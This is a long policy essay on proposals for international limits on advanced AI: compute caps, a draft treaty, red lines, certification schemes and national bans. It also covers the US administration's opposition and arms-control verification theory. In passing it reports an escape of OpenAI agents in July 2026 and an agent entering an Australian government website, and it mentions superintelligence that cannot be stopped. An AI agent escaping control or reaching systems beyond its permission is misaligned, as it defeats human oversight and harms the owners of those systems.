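The most serious technical objection to a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After n years, a run at the cap would then achieve what once took 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years, that is 27 times the cap, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After a little less than six years, it is 500 times the cap, so a developer could legally train a model as capable as Grok 4. Finke likewise assumes that a cap alone would not pause AI progress, even if it were lower than the compute developers commonly use.

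The exact rate is uncertain. The underlying study, by Ho and colleagues (2024), estimated that the compute requirement for language models halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Over three years, that range means the requirement would fall by a factor of between 6 and about 150. A cap might slow the trend, since researchers use large training runs to test new methods. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

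Governments could respond by lowering the cap. To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, they would have to cut it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. The 16-chip threshold would have to fall in proportion, to less than one H100, and inspectors would eventually need to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

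The draft treaty would restrict the research itself. It covers research into making general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, training models across scattered computers, improving the manufacture of AI chips, and designing more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research, and governments would penalise researchers who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

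The number of people affected would depend on where officials drew the line. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, the main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and the most relevant hardware companies employ nearly a million. They hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible. That seems optimistic, because they point out that some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips, and a ban on improving those processes could hold back phones too.

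Scher and colleagues cite American precedents, including a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is compatible with freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. A ban on discussing mathematical ideas that thousands of people already know would be harder to defend in court and to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue alternative approaches to AI without being noticed.

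The research restrictions are probably necessary for a halt that lasts decades, but less clearly so for a shorter delay. If the threefold estimate is right, a cap alone would take more than five years to lose its effect on models as large as Grok 4, which might be enough for a government that only wanted time to improve its safeguards. That government would still need to monitor what existing models were doing. The draft mostly does not restrict how they are used, because it judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also predicts that monitoring will become harder as models improve, and any treaty signed now would start with more capable models than existed then.

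### Red lines on uses and behaviour

A treaty could instead ban specific uses of AI or specific behaviors by AI systems. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The call does not include a draft treaty, and the campaign does not endorse any particular list of bans.

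The call's examples of forbidden uses include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and using superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations. Its examples of forbidden behaviour include the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure. Scientists and diplomats would settle the definitions. The call proposes "robust enforcement mechanisms" but does not specify who would judge violations or what the penalties would be.

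Red lines are less vulnerable to better algorithms than compute thresholds are. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches applies equally to a model trained with 10²² FLOP and one trained with 10²⁶. Red lines would also leave most AI research and business alone, which should make them easier to accept. But a rule about behaviour may apply only after someone has built a system capable of breaking it, and penalizing the developer will not help much if that system is a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

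The wording would also be open to dispute. For example, states could disagree about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 counts as an "uncontrolled release", or whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure. Agreement in principle does not guarantee compliance either. The call describes the ban on mass surveillance as adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, but they adopted it in a non-binding recommendation, and several of them still practise mass surveillance.

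### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators apply them. It would certify countries rather than companies, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. A company that broke the rules would answer to its own government. The proposal would use trade to enforce the rules.

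A country that failed to enforce the standards would lose its certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of its goods made with the help of AI, and could also refuse to sell it AI chips. The scheme leaves governments to agree on what the standards would forbid, and it covers only civilian AI.

This design is attractive because each state would punish violators through its own trade laws, without military strikes or having to persuade a rival to vote for sanctions. It might work well against a small country that wanted to attract careless developers, but it would be harder to use against a large one. If China or the United States lost its certificate, its trading partners would have to give up a great deal of trade to enforce the ban, and many would look for excuses not to. Customs officers would also struggle to identify the goods, since a car or a drug looks the same whether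 or not AI helped to design it.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect and audit projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of models above a compute threshold, with the power to pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Developers could therefore build very large models that passed the audits, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid models of that size.

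Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international regulator, knows how to make superintelligence safe. Without a reliable test, an inspector might have to approve a dangerous system or reject every system. The objection is strong for superintelligence but weaker for more limited dangers that evaluators can test for, such as a model helping people make biological weapons.

The penalties for breaking an AI treaty would depend on how closely the new agency followed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA can withdraw technical help, suspend a member and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions but where the United States and China both have a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA helps to police, also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from compulsory inspections. An AI agency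 with the same exemption would miss most of the companies it was meant to inspect.

Some proposals would go further and allow only one international body to do advanced AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* traces this idea to the American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. Under this monopoly, any outside project would violate the treaty, whatever its safety record. Governments would also have to agree on who would control the monopoly, which would be more powerful than any existing AI company.

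### The bills of 2026

The best-known new texts of 2026 are national bills rather than treaties. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported on proposals in Britain and the United States. In September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence, control the resources needed to build it and promote international agreement on a ban. Private member's bills like this one seldom become law without the government's support.

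*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose a similar ban in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. It could supply much of the domestic law that a president would need to carry out a treaty.

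The bills and the MIRI draft define "superintelligence" differently. Sanders and Casar include AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which could cover systems far less dangerous than the humanity-destroying AI in the MIRI definition. The British bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities. Negotiators who agreed to ban superintelligence would still have to agree on which definition to use.

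ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wants an American ban on superintelligence to lead to a worldwide one, beginning with agreements between pairs of countries. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing development would not remove the danger. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and that Trump had rejected international regulation of AI the day before Sanders and Casar presented it.

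## Why does the Trump administration reject multilateral limits, and are its reasons good?

The Trump administration rejects multilateral limits mainly because it believes the United States is beating China and that the worst warnings about AI are exaggerated. It does not oppose all rules. Kratsios told G7 ministers in December 2025 that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's full benefits, according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. But he wants national governments to write the rules, and the administration has opposed even international bodies that have no power to write them.

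### From Paris to New Delhi

Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, in a line quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Many of his complaints were about European regulation, which he thought could kill a young industry. The United States then refused to sign even the summit's non-binding declaration.

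In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It directed American diplomats to push for innovation and counter Chinese influence in those bodies. Arguing inside international institutions is milder than rejecting them. Two weeks later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) presented the plan as a way for America to become "the global partner of choice".

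Kratsios delivered the total rejection at the Security Council that September, where he also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", as CSIS noted. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech as a firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the idea that the UN would do so "a misrepresentation" and said that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill was right about the UN's two new AI bodies, which can only study and discuss. The administration was still open to some cooperation, since Trump had proposed an international effort against biological weapons the day before the speech.

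In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though no country had asked for a vote when the Assembly created it six months earlier. Because the panel only writes reports, the American vote is good evidence that the administration's objection goes well beyond binding limits.

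Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi later that month, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that AI governance "must be local" and that a focus on "speculative risks" would hold back competition and keep poorer countries out of the AI economy. He advised governments to adopt American technology and build their own industries on it. Yet the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it will evidently sign an international text on AI that requires little of it and suits its priorities.

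The administration also remained open to some cooperation with allies. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that Washington opposed global frameworks but was discussing joint responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

### What Washington sought from the G20, and what it got

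The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and hosted the group's technology and commerce ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Kratsios also asked them to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" (Outlook Business, *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation*). Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

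The ministers agreed on two texts, a ministerial statement (G20, 2026) and *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The table compares them with what American officials requested before the meeting and what Kratsios had argued for in New Delhi.

| Subject | What Washington wanted | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| New oversight bodies | None | Nothing for or against them |
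| Level of governance | National, with no global governance | Members should "preserve national sovereignty" while still allowing "engagement in international discussions" |
| New regulation | Only for novel problems | New rules should focus on novel matters that existing law cannot adequately address |
| Existing regulation | Rules for particular sectors and uses | Sector-specific and "risk-based" approaches, where appropriate |
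| Cost of caution | More attention to opportunities than to speculative risks | Governments should consider the cost of delayed adoption "among other factors" |

Washington therefore got most of the language it wanted on regulation, but not a promise to create no new institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Agreement was easier because the texts require little. Ministers "aim to" follow the principles and may apply them flexibly, and the texts do not mention loss of control. The European Union, a G20 member, can accept the principles and keep its AI Act by arguing that frontier models pose new problems that older laws do not cover.

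China also seems to have found the texts harmless. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that G20 members agreed to the innovation statement, while China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers. Stan argues that G20 language matters even without legal force because national governments cite it when they act at home. That is plausible, but regulators and opponents of regulation could cite this text about equally easily.

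The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has said it will put AI at the centre, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it. Trump used his speech on 22 September to reject "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Arab News reported him saying that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in" and would watch it through the Department of Justice. He also asked other countries to call the technology "super intelligence", because the word "artificial"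 makes it "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He meant the new name to cover all AI, so when his officials reject control of "superintelligence", they are also referring to today's systems.

The Security Council met the next day at the request of France, which held its presidency. The council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, including at a 2024 meeting chaired by Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken. But this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems and the possible loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs before the council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The forum matters because the council can impose obligations on every UN member, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

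This meeting was only a briefing, and Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio spoke before the governments did. Kratsios replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he saw no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures, and that he would limit cooperation to sharing best practices. He pointed out that the federal government already works with frontier developers to test new models and coordinates fixes for security flaws. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

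### Do limits slow innovation and adoption?

Kratsios warned in New Delhi that countries could neglect AI as many neglected nuclear power, which had also promised abundance. Safety rules did help make American reactors slow and expensive to build, although cheap gas and high construction costs also hurt them. But those rules were national, and South Korea accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear facilities while still getting about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors. The comparison is a fair warning about heavy regulation by any government, but it gives little reason to reject international inspection.

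The argument also blurs the difference between developing AI and using it. Kratsios calls adoption "the critical bottleneck" and names lack of trust as one of two main reasons Americans adopt AI slowly. Most of the proposed treaties would limit training new models but let hospitals and businesses keep the ones they have. If people hesitate because they do not trust AI, outside safety checks might speed adoption.

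The objection is much stronger against a low cap on training compute, such as the one in the MIRI draft. That cap would stop most work on new general-purpose models, including work that might have led to useful medicines. A treaty that required only audits would do less to delay this work, though the delay would depend on how long the auditors took.

Vance and Kratsios add that safety rules protect large companies from smaller rivals, since a big company can more easily pay for lawyers and tests. This happens in other industries, but a threshold that applied only to the largest training runs would mostly avoid it, because few small companies can afford them. Large companies' support for rules has also been mixed. *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that American aims at the G20 largely matched those of the biggest AI companies,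 which want less regulation or a hand in writing it. Three weeks later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for more international cooperation than Washington would accept.

### Would China control the rules?

The worry about Chinese influence has some basis. Chinese companies have proposed facial recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose standards many poorer countries adopt. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that the UN should play a "central role" in AI governance. China can often find a majority in bodies where every country has one vote. It has now also founded its own AI organisation.

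A treaty does not have to give every country an equal vote. The MIRI draft would let the United States block decisions by the treaty's Executive Council, and the country already has a veto at the UN Security Council. Staying away is also a poor way to limit a rival's influence. When the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members, almost no other country voted with the United States. Axios reported that people from China's AI safety institutes spoke at an event on AI red lines during the 2025 General Assembly, but no American official did.

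China does not seem eager to bind itself, either. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as "not opposed" to oversight within the UN. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that neither China nor the United States supported a call for binding safety measures in September 2026 by the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European. Beijing may be more interested in prestige and access to technology than in a treaty that restrains both powers. This gives Washington reason to distrust Chinese proposals, but it hardly supports the idea that binding limits are a Chinese project.

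### Should each country govern AI for itself?

"The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Security Council. "You should do the same for your people." This is his most principled argument. Citizens who dislike their government's AI rules can vote it out, but they have no such power over an international regulator. Countries also have different needs. One with few doctors, for example, might reasonably accept more risk from medical AI than one with many.

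The argument works best for harms that stay within one country. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty will not protect Americans from a pandemic that somebody abroad started with AI's help. Sovereignty also gives Australian voters no say over OpenAI's training methods, even though an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Kratsios could answer that governments should pursue attackers and careless companies under existing law. That may be adequate for a stolen file, but it would be little use after a pandemic.

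Joining a treaty can also be an exercise of sovereignty, since a treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. The sovereignty objection is therefore weak against an agreement that countries are free to join or leave, but very strong against the MIRI draft, which would permit attacks on countries that have not joined.

Inside the United States, the administration has not applied the principle that governance "must be local". In December 2025, Trump promised an executive order to override state AI laws because "there must be only One Rulebook" (Duffy, 2025, *Trump says he'll sign executive order blocking state AI regulations*). Earlier that year, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to Trump's plan on much the same grounds that Kratsios uses against the UN. One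 can defend national rules over both state and international ones because the United States has a single market and a national electorate. But Trump's complaint that companies cannot seek "50 Approvals" is also an argument for common international rules, which would spare companies from seeking approval in almost 200 countries.

### Are international commitments merely symbolic?

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that countries should not join efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". His objection to symbolic efforts is largely fair. The summit declarations have had little measurable effect, and the Stimson Center argues that the UN's deliberations are too slow to keep up with AI.

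Kratsios criticizes weak promises as symbolic but also rejects stronger ones as a loss of self-government, which suggests that weakness is not his main objection. His two categories leave out modest agreements with some practical effect, such as a duty to warn other countries about a dangerous incident. By his standard, the administration's own Carolina Principles are also symbolic, because they create no obligations and no way to check compliance.

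### Would the United States give up its lead?

The administration's best reason is competition with China. Trump says China is the only one happy about attempts to restrain AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He would probably be right if the United States slowed down alone. An equal limit could also hurt the United States, because a compute cap on both countries would stop it from using its larger supply of chips to stay ahead.

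The value of the lead depends on whether it will last. In the worked example, the leader got 3 from mutual restraint and 4 from mutual racing, before accounting for risk. Suppose it gets 4 from racing only if it keeps its lead, and 1 if its rival overtakes it. If k is the probability that it stays ahead, racing is worth 4k + (1 − k), or 1 + 3k, which is more than 3 only if k is above two thirds. Including the 4 per cent risk of a catastrophe that reduces the leader's payoff by 20 lowers the value of racing by 0.8, so the leader must be more than 93 per cent sure of staying ahead for racing to be the better choice. A government that feared losing its lead would have good reason to negotiate while it was still ahead.

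Trump sounds confident in the American lead, but he has also said that it "won't last long" if all 50 states regulate AI. Outlook Business reports that Chinese open-weight models increasingly compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the example assumes that both sides obey the treaty. A president who expected China to cheat would need much less confidence in his lead to prefer racing.

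The argument also depends on the danger being small, and the administration makes a weak case for that. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", and told the General Assembly that the people predicting disaster were the same ones who had warned about global warming. The comparison is poor, because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists expected. The government also acts as if some of the warnings about AI have merit. It tests frontier models, and Trump boasts of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he apparently accepts that some models need restraint, as long as he decides which ones.

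The administration also has a commercial interest, which officials describe more generously in their speeches. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the administration has an added incentive to keep other countries within the American technology ecosystem. Common limits on AI could shrink the market for American technology, which would give the administration a reason to oppose them even without competition from China.

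### Objections that would outlast Trump

A different president could still have good reasons to refuse a treaty. One is that delaying advanced AI could lead to deaths it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in 20, each year of delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths, or 0.04 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by almost 4 points, and a 30-year delay by 11.

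People who think racing carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction could accept the ten-year delay even on the more hopeful assumption about medicine. They should hesitate over a 30-year delay, and the MIRI researchers think their restrictions might last for decades. The calculation is crude. It counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as that of a child and ignores future generations, and correcting either would favour delay. It also assumes that delay makes the world safer, but a treaty that merely drove development into secret laboratories would lead to more deaths without reducing the danger.

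Another objection is that whoever enforces the limits could abuse that power. Kratsios warned that centralised management "in the name of safety" makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyrannical control". An ambitious government would be tempted to take over an agency that could enter any data centre, shut down chips and ban research. The danger would be greatest if the agency also had the only advanced AI. Negotiators could reduce this danger by forbidding the agency to build AI, giving the agency a fixed term and requiring inspectors from rival countries to work together.

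Without a treaty, power could still end up in very few hands. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Trump's alternative puts a great deal of trust in one person. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Fear of concentrated power is a good reason to keep an international agency weak, but a much less convincing one for leaving the decisions to a few companies and a president.

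Military enforcement is harder to make safe, because governments will sometimes accuse the innocent. Suppose that 2 countries out of 100 are cheating, and that intelligence agencies suspect 90 per cent of cheats but also 5 per cent of honest countries. They will suspect about two cheats and five honest countries, so nearly three quarters of their suspicions will be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A mistaken attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, a disaster the treaty is supposed to make less likely. Nonzero points out that a race could also lead to such an attack. But a treaty can do without military enforcement, and most of the proposals do.

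Finally, a country that secretly breaks a limit gains an advantage over those that keep to it. After the Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States had given up its own. An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way. A secret project would probably be easier to hide in China than in the United States, where employees talk to journalists, shareholders sue and courts can order companies to hand over documents. This is a strong argument against a treaty that nobody can check, but how far it applies to a treaty with inspections depends on how well the inspections work.

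### How new is the refusal?

The Biden administration was friendlier to international cooperation, but it never proposed an international limit on frontier models. It joined the Bletchley Declaration, signed the Council of Europe convention and sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was not binding. While negotiating the convention, American diplomats pressed for lighter treatment of private companies. Biden also restricted exports of AI chips to China and wanted the United States to stay ahead. His national security adviser introduced AI policy to military officers by telling them that Eisenhower had wanted a college "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine" (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

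American reluctance to join treaties is much older than AI. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. The closest precedent for AI is George W. Bush's refusal in 2001 to accept inspections under the ban on biological weapons. His officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose American companies' secrets, and a president could say the same about AI inspectors today. But the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. It had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so joining required it to give up little that it still wanted.

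A future Democratic president might therefore also refuse a strict treaty, and would struggle to find the 67 senators needed to approve one. The Trump administration differs from its predecessors in its hostility to non-binding forums, its pressure on other governments not to create oversight bodies, and its claim that the most serious danger is invented.

Trump softened his tone in November 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he told CBS's "60 Minutes" "I don't mind guardrails", but that he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He added that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong as a general statement, because China has required security assessments for many public generative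 AI services since 2023. But those rules mostly govern content and do not limit how capable a model may become.

Trump said he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, which suggests he meant an American law. Neither report describes him offering to accept an international limit. But a law that let the government restrain frontier developers would remove one practical obstacle to a later international agreement.

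## Why do rival great powers rarely agree to limits?

Even if Congress gave a president the power to restrain frontier AI developers, he would still need China to accept a similar limit. Rival powers have seldom accepted limits on anything that matters to their security. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other for 40 years and still signed several arms agreements, so distrust alone cannot explain why such limits are rare.

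### Fear and relative gains

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds, the first then feels less safe than before, and both may end up heavily armed although neither wanted a war. AI can easily create this dilemma because governments can often use the same model to defend and attack. A model that finds software flaws helps a government repair its own networks and break into other people's. A rival can see that the model exists but not what its owners intend, so it will probably prepare for an attack.

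Governments may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Suppose a state values an agreement at its own gain minus w times its rival's gain, where w is between 0 and 1. If the state would gain 2 and its rival 3, it values the agreement at 2 − 3w and refuses if w is above two thirds. If w is 1 for both states, no agreement can attract both, because one state can gain relative to the other only if the other loses relative to it.

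Concern about relative gains should be strong between two powers as closely matched as the United States and China. But a state that cared only about relative gains (w = 1) would not mind a disaster that hurt both sides equally, and no government thinks like that. Relative gains therefore explain failed deals over ordinary advantages better than they explain a failure to prevent a shared catastrophe.

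Two states that would both gain from a deal may still fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, and argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce it.

### The transparency trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals usually fail to reach a deal because of the inspections needed to detect cheating. Inspectors who see enough of a state's facilities to confirm that it is complying may also see enough to help its rival defeat it.

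In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming or attacking. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Inspections detect an attempt with probability τ. In slightly simplified notation, a deal with inspections is possible only if both of these conditions hold:

- Transparency: δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k
- Security: 1 + δE(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

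δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one, and 1/(1 − δ) is the total value they have to share. S is what the deal saves them compared with the punishment that follows cheating. N is what B could get from a conflict once it had armed, P is what B gets if A punishes it, and C is what B gets with no deal. E(τ) is what A could get by turning on B using whatever the inspectors had learned.

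Under the first condition, B must expect to lose at least as much from cheating as it gains. Under the second, A's return from exploiting the inspections plus B's return from expelling the inspectors and arming must not exceed the total value. If it does, no division of that value will keep both states in the deal.

More intrusive inspections raise τ, which makes the first condition easier to satisfy, but they also raise E(τ), which makes the second harder. If τ_min is the lowest τ that satisfies the first condition and τ_max is the highest that satisfies the second, a deal with inspections requires τ_min ≤ τ_max. States can do without inspections only if their own spies and satellites already raise τ to at least τ_min.

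In the earlier payoff example, cheating brought 0.6 and mutual restraint was worth 1.8 more than mutual racing. If the penalty for cheating is 1, inspectors must catch more than 60 per cent of violations. Suppose inspections also reveal secrets worth 2τ to a state that breaks the deal and races, where τ is the detection rate. That state will keep the deal as long as 2τ is no more than 1.8, so any detection rate above 60 per cent and up to 90 per cent works. If the secrets are worth 4τ, the upper limit falls to 45 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection works.

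In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. Inspectors could watch closely enough to see cheating as it began, so the other state would be no worse placed to respond than without a deal.

That conclusion is too hopeful for AI, because the model leaves out a limit's cost to the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman mention that banning all motor vehicles in the 1920s would have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check, though the economic cost might have been too high. A limit on AI has a similar cost, so even perfectly discreet inspectors might not be enough to secure an agreement.

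### How well does the history fit?

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq repeatedly obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and Washington concluded that it had something to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he and his officials worried about his safety. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was encouraging attempts to overthrow him. Most of the obstruction took place at his palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office concealed weapons work and also ran his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have put his life at risk.

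Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. They could not agree to limit armies and aircraft, since factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

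The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its later proposal limited the most intrusive inspections to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Moscow could still have hidden some violations, but both sides considered the remaining risk acceptable.

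This is good evidence that officials worried about spying, but it is less clear how often that worry decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in two centuries, but the trade-off did not cause all of that arming. They report in the appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and look bad.

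Politics probably mattered too, since the missile treaty followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network.

### Counting chips and reading code

Inspectors could count the AI chips at a declared data centre by comparing serial numbers with a register, without reading any data. The visit would still reveal how much computing power the site has and which parts an attacker should hit. In China, it might also reveal how many chips had arrived in breach of American export controls. But satellites can already see large data centres, and the inspectors would learn nothing about how to build a better model. The trade-off between verification and secrecy therefore looks fairly mild, at least for a treaty that limits how many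 chips a site may hold.

The risk of exposing secrets is much more severe if inspectors read the code that a developer uses to train a model. Reading it would help them tell whether the developer was using a forbidden method, but training methods are also among the developer's most valuable secrets. A rival that learns a better method may be able to use it at once, whereas knowing a missile's length is not enough to build the missile. The MIRI draft treaty assumes that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, a state whose methods were a year behind could gain as much from reading its rival's code as from tripling its stock of chips.

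The same draft would give inspectors all the code for medium-sized training runs. Its cap on compute would make stolen methods less useful while the treaty lasted, but they would be very useful to the first state that left. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could read sensitive material and report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to keep spies out, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep them out.

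### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have limited some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two features, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets if the technology is widely used.

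| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from 1970: states agreed on limits | Warships: states agreed on limits and mostly relied on their own intelligence |
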